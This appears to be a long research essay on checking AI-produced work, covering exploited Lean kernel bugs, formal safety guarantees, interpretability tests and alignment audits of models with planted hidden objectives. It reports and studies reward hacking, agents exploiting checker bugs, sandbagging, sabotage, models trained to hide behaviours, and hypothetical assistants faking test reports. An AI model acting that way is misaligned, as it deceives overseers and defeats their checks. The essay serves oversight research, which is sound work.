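de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it passed. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition. The version of nanoda that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received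 a report that isolated the fault.

An honest mistake would be very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs, but a search for a way past the checker could find them, and any false statement would then pass. The one-in-a-million error rate in the earlier calculation therefore applies only if the proof's author is not looking for bugs. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But the agents in Anthropic's April experiment found ways around their scoring system that the researchers had not predicted, so it would be unwise to assume that agents will not start exploiting Lean bugs unasked.

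In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on a rival system, doubts the value of a second checker. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first missed, and blames Lean's design for putting too much into the kernel. De Moura partly answered this two days later, reporting that a cybersecurity AI at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. The AI was deliberately searching for bugs, so this doesn't show how often a second checker would catch an error that the first missed in an actual proof, but the main reason to have one is to guard against deliberate attacks.

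Lean's developers have since added kernels that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that its logic never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official kernel has checked this proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, to guard against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program.

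Claude helped write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. That would be circular if con-leche were the only check, but a false proof would also have had to pass the official kernel and several checkers from other developers, all in their current versions.

### Proofs in ordinary prose

More than half of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October had no Lean code. Three of these have since been retracted because of a sign error. Prose proofs skip steps, and a reader has to decide which were safe to skip. If each step of a 200-step proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that a referee misses, the proof has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one such error.

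In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five simple, unpublished conjectures in optimization, with one or two background papers for each. Its proofs were nearly correct on three, and on one of these it refuted the conjecture they had in mind and proved a different bound. It failed on the other two, with proofs that looked convincing until a detailed examination revealed deep flaws. Models have improved greatly since then, but any proof checked only by a human reader could still contain errors that look plausible.

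A formal proof of a theorem does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The argument factored the polynomial incorrectly as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the original gives 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which therefore does not support the written argument.

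*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT wrote and an AI tool, Aristotle, formalized. The researchers later found a gap in ChatGPT's written proof. They translated the formal proof back into ordinary language to learn how it could be complete, and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

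Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the Lean code give different bounds for a lemma in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The paper's bound uses four extra derivatives and the code's uses five, so the code proves a weaker result. They don't claim that the paper's lemma is wrong, and they accept that the main theorem is correct. But anyone who wants to reuse the lemma needs to check it separately.

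### How many AI solutions answer the question

Two evaluations in 2026 distinguished correct solutions from solutions to the intended problem. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a Google DeepMind system 700 Erdős problems that the database listed as open. The system produced 212 candidate solutions. Experts judged 63 of them technically correct, but only 13, about 6 percent of the candidates, meaningfully addressed the intended problem. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of new solutions at four.

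The other evaluation used formal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom review an experiment in which an agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four. In one case, whether the problem was resolved depended on what Erdős meant by "density". Formal checking had removed the errors in reasoning, but people still had to decide which proofs answered the original problems.

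| Evaluation | Correct as stated | Answered the intended problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, prose solutions | 63 solutions | 13 | 21% |
| Formal statements reviewed by Adamczewski and Bloom | 7 problems | 4 | 57% |

The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the problems and the systems were different. Newer models have also overtaken both systems, but stronger models still misread questions. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra Pro, a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and fresh copies of the same models accepted 84 percent of these. Many of the counterexamples exploited a missing condition. One was the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture's authors probably hadn't meant to include. No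 experts checked the solutions, so the study doesn't establish how many of the conjectures the models settled.

The best remedy is to agree on the formal statement before the AI starts. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for 68 difficult Erdős problems, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems database, chose or reviewed each statement. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) found that models could settle 147 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, but these are easier and of uncertain importance. An AI wrote the formal statements for these conjectures, so a pass is weaker evidence that the model answered what people had asked.

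### The debate over computer proofs

Philosophers began arguing about computer proofs after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions have different colors. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to more than a thousand cases and used a computer to check them.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read it through and follow it. The theorem therefore rests partly on an empirical claim, that the computer worked properly. Tymoczko imagined a community that reveres a brilliant mathematician named Simon and comes to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that "the computer says" has the same form, although people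 have better grounds for trusting computers.

The objection applies even more strongly to the Riemann proof, which has 17 million lines and would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. But "Simon says" offers no way to examine Simon's reasoning, whereas anyone can run a Lean proof through many checkers and test those checkers on other proofs. The theorem still depends on an empirical claim about machines, but people can now test that claim without trusting Claude.

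Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing it, simplifying it and using it in other work. They thought this would never happen with formal proofs that computer programs are correct, because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to read. They were wrong that people wouldn't trust a machine-checked proof that nobody has read. However, the Riemann proof did go through a social process. Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and rival programmers had supplied the checkers. Mathematicians had only begun to simplify the argument and find other uses for it.

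Tyler Burge replied to arguments like Tymoczko's in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless they have a reason for doubt. Seeing the computer's output gives them access to the result, much as seeing a printed page does, but it is not part of what justifies the result. Knowledge gained this way could therefore be as independent of experience as any other mathematical knowledge. This may be right about the nature of the knowledge, but it gives little practical help with AI proofs in prose, because a checker who knows that models write convincing errors already has a reason for doubt.

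Kenny Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) offers a more useful standard. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion by considering the steps, without having to trust the author. Some strong evidence isn't transferable. For example, a common method for testing whether a large number is prime uses randomly chosen numbers. If the large number isn't prime, each random choice has at least a 75 percent chance of revealing this, so the chance that 20 choices all miss it is less than one in a trillion. But a reader who sees only the 20 choices can't tell whether the author made them at random or searched for 20 that would reveal nothing. This is the same problem as with the forty rewards, and the reader can solve it by making new random choices.

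A long Lean proof does not strictly meet Easwaran's standard, because the expert runs a program instead of considering each step. It still achieves the standard's purpose, since the expert has to trust some checking software but does not have to trust the author.

### From a theorem to a trained model

A theorem about AI safety has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system is safe." Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a real model. In the earlier reviewer example, Lean could confirm that 300 false reports have about a 5 percent chance of all escaping inspection, but the calculation assumes that inspections are independent. Suppose instead that the reviewer picks one day in every hundred at random and reads all of that day's reports. Each report still has a 1 percent chance of inspection, but if the assistant makes all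 300 false reports on the same day, they have a 99 percent chance of all escaping. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because the inspections aren't independent.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out the most ambitious plan for using proofs in this area. The plan has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. An AI could write the proof, and people would not need to trust that AI, for the same reasons that apply to Lean.

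Andrew Dickson criticised plans of this kind in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, Dickson argued, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model of that world. To prove that an AI's actions will never harm anyone's health, for instance, researchers would need a far more detailed model of the human body than any they have. Defenders can reply that a world model does not have to be exact if it allows for a range of behavior wide enough to include the real behavior. This works for a narrow, well-understood system, such as a piece of software, but nobody knows how to specify such a range for everything a general-purpose agent might do.

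A formal specification, like a mathematical statement, has to be checked to see whether it means what was intended, but there is less to check it against. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis says, whereas honesty has no agreed formal definition. Suppose a company proves that its coding assistant never reports that a test passed unless the log contains a successful test run. The assistant could still mislead the user, without violating the theorem, by writing a test that checks nothing, running it and reporting that it passed.

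Even a proof about a particular trained network can fail to hold when the network runs on a computer. Researchers can sometimes prove that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter how a network classifies it. Many programs that produce these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this discrepancy to find slightly altered images that changed a network's classification, even though a verifier had certified that this was impossible.

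A checker should write out a safety theorem's assumptions and look for evidence on each one. If there are five, and each has a 95 percent chance of holding for the real system, the chance that all five hold is at least 75 percent, whether or not the assumptions are independent. The proof justifies only that much confidence in its conclusion, even if every kernel accepts it.

Theorems about the ordinary software around a model need fewer doubtful assumptions. The company could build a program that blocks any report that a test passed unless the testing software has returned "passed", and prove that the program always does this. The proof would hold whatever the assistant had learned in training. But if the testing software returns "passed" whenever it times out, the program will let those false reports through without violating the theorem.

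## Testing an AI's explanation of a model's behaviour

Someone has to test an explanation of a model's behaviour on the model itself, because a false explanation can be just as clear and consistent as a true one. A checked proof doesn't need this kind of test, since it contains everything that supports its theorem.

AI systems now propose many explanations of models' behaviour. Some concern what part of a network represents, for example that a certain pattern of activity in a coding assistant stands for "the tests did not run". Others concern causes, for example that the assistant makes false reports because its instructions tell it to be brief. A network can represent something without using it, so claims about causes need extra tests.

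### Describing a feature and scoring the description

As a language model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it helps represent many things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find a large set of directions and approximate each list by combining just a few of them. They call these directions features. One feature might be active whenever the text mentions Paris.

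There are usually too many features for people to describe, so researchers have other models do it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes early work from 2023 in which GPT-4 explained single neurons and then simulated their activity from the explanations. A typical version now has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record where the feature is active.
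2. Show some of the excerpts to an explainer model, which writes a short description, such as "mentions of Paris".
3. Give a scorer model the description and some new excerpts, without revealing which of them activate the feature.
4. Compare the scorer's predictions with the feature's real activity.

*Group-SAE* (2024) uses two scores. In detection, the scorer decides whether an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it picks out the words that activate it.

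The experiments in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) add some useful precautions. The excerpts used to write a feature's description come from different articles than those used to score it, and both sets include weak activations as well as strong ones. Two models from different companies each write descriptions and score the other's. In a harder test, the excerpts that don't activate the feature activate a similar one instead.

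Without the harder test, a description that is too broad can score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score because it covers every case where the feature was active. Suppose one excerpt in 500 contains "stop", and one in ten of those contains "don't stop" or "can't stop". In a test with 50 active excerpts and 50 random inactive ones, there is a 91 percent chance that none of the inactive ones contains "stop", so the description gets a perfect score even though nine in ten excerpts that contain "stop" do not activate the feature.

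The test data can also let a scorer predict correctly without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in such data. A simple control is to give the scorer the description of an unrelated feature. If the scorer still predicts well, its predictions don't depend on the description.

### Changing the feature

Good predictions show only that a feature tends to accompany something. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), researchers have verified explanations by intervention for most of the field's history, which means changing the network's internal state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

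*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how an agent can test whether a model represents gender and whether it uses that information. The agent first trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict gender from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the model represents gender in some form. The agent then pushes the activations in the direction the probe found. If this changes the model's output in the expected way, the model probably uses the information.

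Suppose the coding assistant makes a false report in 100 of 1,000 jobs. An AI finds a feature that is active in 90 of those 100 jobs and in 18 of the other 900. The AI's explanation is that the feature represents an intention to mislead the user, and that this intention causes the false reports. The feature correctly classifies 90 percent of the jobs with false reports and 98 percent of the others, and it might do just as well on new jobs.

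But suppose the real cause is the faulty testing software, which returns "passed" whenever it times out, and the feature only registers a long wait. Timeouts then produce both the feature's activity and the false reports. Three experiments, with invented results, could reveal this:

| Experiment | Prediction if the intention is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off in the 90 jobs | Most of the false reports disappear | 87 remain |
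| Switch it on in 90 jobs without a timeout | Many false reports appear | 2 appear |
| Keep the long wait but change "passed" to "timed out" in the 90 jobs | Many of the false reports remain | 4 remain |

Switching the feature off alone would not refute the explanation, because the network might hold the same information elsewhere. Correcting the message is more informative, because the false reports then nearly vanish while the feature stays active.

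A successful intervention can also mislead, because a large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will disrupt its behaviour. The experimenter should therefore keep the change within the feature's normal range and compare its effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

### Explanations that can rebuild an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score explanations in another way. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The two train together, and their score is

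fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. The text may still be wrong about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a text can score well without being readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They also found confabulations, which are false claims about what the model had read. For example, if the model had read a passage about a historical dynasty, the explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme was usually right,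 and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

The researchers therefore checked explanations in other ways. One explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the first line of a rhyming couplet, was already planning to end the second with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit references in the explanation with mouse references, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. When this steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, so the explanation was probably right about the plan but incomplete.

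Later work has reduced the number of false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use a different training signal that slows the growth of confabulation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduce confabulation, but find that long training can make the explanations worse for some auditing tasks. Reconstruction scores tend to improve with training, so a better score does not guarantee more useful explanations.

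### Changing the prompt

A claim that a model does something because of a feature of its input is easier to test, since anyone who can use the model can change the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated such tests with a system named CHIVE in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Google's Gemma model was explaining a program with a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

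The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This supports the explanation that Gemma relies on names that suggest a range, over the narrower one that the word "max" is responsible.

Before the experiments start, CHIVE sets the yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. A separate model applies that question to every response, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit its explanation. An experiment counts as showing an effect only if the rate of the behaviour changes by at least 50 percentage points. This threshold is cautious, because with 30 responses in each condition and rates near 50 percent, the difference has a standard error of about 13 points. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects as established, because they expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete.

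They also used the experiments to test three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change Gemma's behaviour, with or without a tool. They measured how often Claude would rank a random true claim above a random false one, and no tool changed this by more than about one percentage point. The tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never how they were connected. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

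These tools may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but many hypotheses are easy to guess. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models short descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with their tool. For every behaviour, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The two models may have remembered one of the four, planning ahead in poetry, because it had already been published as a finding about another model. If plausible causes are this easy to think of, the difficult part is finding out which one is right.

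### Planting a behaviour for an auditor to find

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a real model's behaviour. To test an AI auditor against a known answer, they also train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether the auditor can find it. They often train the model not to admit the behaviour.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes three AI agents that audit models. The first investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. The agent identified this objective in 13 percent of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. The second agent wrote tests for specified behaviours, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without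 it. The third held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models in total. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

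| Test | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 model with a hidden objective | One agent | 13% |
| The same model | Many agents, pooled | 42% |
| AuditBench | Agent with ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | Agent with the best tool Sheshadri and colleagues tested | 58.0% |

The best tool has another model write many opening passages for the target to continue outside the chat format. Training on documents made models much easier to audit this way, probably because the tool resembles that training. The hardest group to audit learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

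AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses matches the planted behaviour, even if the other nine are wrong. An auditor with the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them in every run and score 71 percent without examining any model. Haiku 4.5 probably didn't have the list, but later models may, since the benchmark is now public.

### False alarms

An auditor that suspects every model will find every planted behaviour, so a test also needs models without one. Some tools create false leads. One AuditBench tool alters a model's activations to make it more honest, but this often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. Auditors using it succeeded in only 22.3 percent of runs.

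In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small addition to a model that makes it describe its own learned behaviours. An auditor using this adapter succeeded on AuditBench 59 percent of the time, about as often as with Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool. But when a model lacks the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to make it report some of them anyway. Reports of something like sandbagging appeared in 33.0 percent of responses from two models trained to sandbag (underperform on purpose), and in 15.8 percent of responses from models that had other planted behaviours and did not sandbag. If one model in 20 sandbags, a single such report raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 5 percent to only about 10 percent.

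The adapter can also report a model's behaviours without identifying their cause. On a copy of the model with the hidden objective, it reported 16 of 52 related behaviours but never the objective itself.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test with two benign models and three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but this evidence got lost among thousands of other conversations. The person found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

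The benign models also showed some warning signs, and in one conversation a benign model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Clearing two benign models is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. An auditor with a 78 percent false alarm rate would still clear both 5 percent of the time. The auditor would have to clear 29 benign models in a row to rule out a rate of 10 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

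### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow subject changes its activations in a way that often reveals the subject, even on unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary training data makes these changes harder to see.

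Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects whether interpretability tools can find a planted behaviour. They used seven methods to train models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then looked for it with four interpretability tools. Success depended heavily on the training method. Quirks acquired during a model's normal training were often harder to find than quirks added by separate training afterwards. Quirks learned from another model's answers were generally much harder still. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in commercial models.

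Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools that work on planted behaviours didn't help with natural ones. A model with a planted secret often has activations related to something that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can look for this. The natural causes in their study were parts of the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so they didn't stand out. The study used the tools only to read activations, not change them, and covered behaviours that a prompt edit could explain, so it doesn't show that the tools fail on every natural behaviour.

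AI auditing tools have had some success on real models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says that Anthropic's parallel-conversation agent found behaviours that the company described in its report on Claude 4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its output suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompts, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But nobody knows how many natural behaviours the auditors missed, so we can't calculate a success rate from these cases.

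The difference matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the auditor raises a false alarm on 10 percent of clean models. If the auditor detects 58 percent of real faults, finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault to about 5 percent. If the auditor detects only 22 percent, as auditors did on average with AuditBench's hardest group, the probability is still about 9 percent.

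### Grading an agent against published explanations

Researchers can also test an interpretability agent by having it repeat published research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six tasks in which researchers had already explained a circuit, a set of network parts that together do a particular job. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent designed experiments to work out what each part does, and GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed to do fairly well, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the scores.

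Claude already knew at least one of the answers. When asked about the Mary and John circuit without any experiments, it listed the individual parts and their functions. It had not mentioned this knowledge during the task, and a reader would not easily have noticed it because most of Claude's explanations used different terms from the original paper. On other tasks, it could guess a plausible answer from the kind of problem.

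To see whether the agent was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70 percent, then dropped sharply, so the agent was using the results to some extent. Its steady accuracy up to that point could be due to memory or to patterns still visible in the partly scrambled results.

The published explanations could also be wrong. One paper described part of a circuit as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. A grader that rewards agreement with the paper would penalize the agent for justified doubt.

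One proposed test needs no human answer for comparison. If two parts of a network do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts together parts that can be swapped with little effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the researchers' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, random groupings scored −0.28 to −0.18, and the agent's averages were between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent did better than chance but mostly worse than the researchers, whose own scores were modest. The test checks only which parts belong together, so the agent could group them correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

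### What would refute an explanation

Popper asked whether an explanation rules anything out. The explanation "the assistant makes false reports because it wants to please the user" rules nothing out until someone specifies what should change the behaviour. Before running the experiments, whoever proposes an explanation should state what to change, which way the behaviour should move and by roughly how much, and which similar changes should have no effect. The explanation of Gemma's mistake would have failed if the error had remained common with the names "a" and "b", or if "upper" and "lower" had eliminated it.

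Different claims fail in different ways:

- "This feature represents X" fails if the feature is often inactive when X is present, or often active in similar cases without X.
- "The model uses this feature to do Y" is in serious doubt if changing the feature within its normal range leaves Y unchanged, once the experimenter has looked for copies of the same information elsewhere in the network.
- "The model does Y because of Z" fails if removing Z alone leaves Y as common as before, unless another cause takes over.

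An AI can rewrite a failed explanation in seconds by adding an exception for the result that contradicted it. The new version may be right, but it needs testing with new prompts and new interventions.

A human proposer should have to pass all of these tests too. People wrote the doubtful description of the part that attends to the previous word, and they can also mistake a feature that predicts false reports for the cause of those reports. The check for memorized findings is different because it tests the proposer, not the explanation. If Claude remembers a correct account of a circuit, interventions on the network can still confirm it, but the account's agreement with the published paper is no evidence that Claude could explain a circuit nobody has studied.

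## Choosing who checks the work

A company that wants to check an AI agent's alignment research can ask its own experts, another AI model, several models together, or an outside organization. How far it can rely on any of them depends partly on whether checking alignment research is easier than producing it, which researchers have debated for years.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

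Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that if AI systems produce most of the research, people can spend their time evaluating it, which in many fields is easier than producing it. For example, most people can compare two phones, but very few could build a better one.

Leike's main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77 percent agreement means that each committee rejects 46 percent of the papers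 the other accepts. Two committees can also agree because they overlooked the same flaw.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, took a similar view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development, though he offered this as practical experience and did not argue for it at length. He also expected alignment to provide less feedback than most fields. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to correct their mistakes in time.

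Christiano was replying to *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of objections by Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argued that people cannot inspect a very capable AI's plan and work out its consequences, because the plan may rely on facts about the world that they don't know. He compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold. An AI that understands its situation could also choose its outputs to deceive the people inspecting them.

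Most of this concerns systems far more capable than their checkers, whereas Leike wanted to supervise systems only somewhat better than people at alignment research. But Yudkowsky also held that the field could not recognize real progress even when people made it, which would make any alignment research hard to check.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that people can check even ordinary goods well. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that most things in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, probably have faults he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects AI alignment research to have hidden faults for the same reason. His earlier *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) describes a client who insists that an expert draw seven red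 lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink, and compares this client to people who delegate work they could not do themselves.

In the discussion of the 2024 post, Wentworth added the case of a contractor who delivers a large amount of code. To verify that the code has no security holes, the client would have to specify formally what it should do, which can take as much work as writing the code. Another participant explained that checking a program can even be harder than writing it, because an author can use only methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever methods the author chose.

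Leike had already conceded that finding a deliberately hidden flaw in code may take longer than rewriting the code, especially if the code isn't safe to run. He also noted that a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in the model's training, and that a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

Christiano and Leike claim that checking takes less effort than producing, while Wentworth doubts that checkers catch enough of the faults that matter. These claims partly address different questions, so both can be right. Finding a fault in the coding assistant's new reward may take a hundredth of the work of inventing the reward, but a reviewer may still miss it. A company deciding whether to accept a result mainly needs to know how often bad results pass.

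### Selecting for what looks good

A 2022 discussion of Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, made the disagreement more precise. One participant imagined that 2²⁰⁰ short proposals would look promising to a human reviewer but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would then almost certainly fail, and selecting more strongly for what looks promising would not help.

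A critic objected that the counting argument would equally show that nearly all persuasive human research is bad, even though researchers don't pick at random from every document that could persuade a colleague. The response was that people can inspect their own reasoning while they work, and their colleagues usually assume that they are trying to get things right. The counting argument therefore applies best to an AI trained only to impress reviewers, since nothing in that training favors proposals that work.

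The length of the review also matters. One participant thought that fooling people is easier than doing good work when an evaluation is short, but that good work soon becomes easier when evaluations are long and informed critics look for holes. Others doubted this, pointing to philosophy, where flawed arguments have survived long scrutiny, and to cryptography. One of them suggested that most of the work behind a modern cipher went into learning which attacks a cipher has to resist, and only a small part into designing it. Checking a new cipher now takes little effort because cryptographers have already done that work, but alignment researchers have done much less of the equivalent work in their field.

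The discussion also separated a strong claim, that people can avoid accepting any bad proposals, from a weaker one, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. For the strong claim, accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because an AI can always write more. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is sound. If a cautious checker accepts half of the sound proposals and one in 1,000 of the unsound ones, about 83 percent of the accepted proposals are sound. If a generous checker accepts every sound proposal and 5 percent of the unsound ones, only about 17 percent are.

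### Which research is hard to evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that the answer depends on the kind of research. In some work, people only need to know whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, they must also judge whether an experiment was sound and how to interpret it, but they can test the interpretation with further experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they still disagree widely afterwards.

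Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. He worries more about conceptual work, such as identifying new threats and developing alignment strategies that nobody can test yet. This distinction fits the evidence from earlier sections. People could test the methods from Anthropic's two searches on new data, but they had no similar way to test whether the benchmarks covered everything important about deception.

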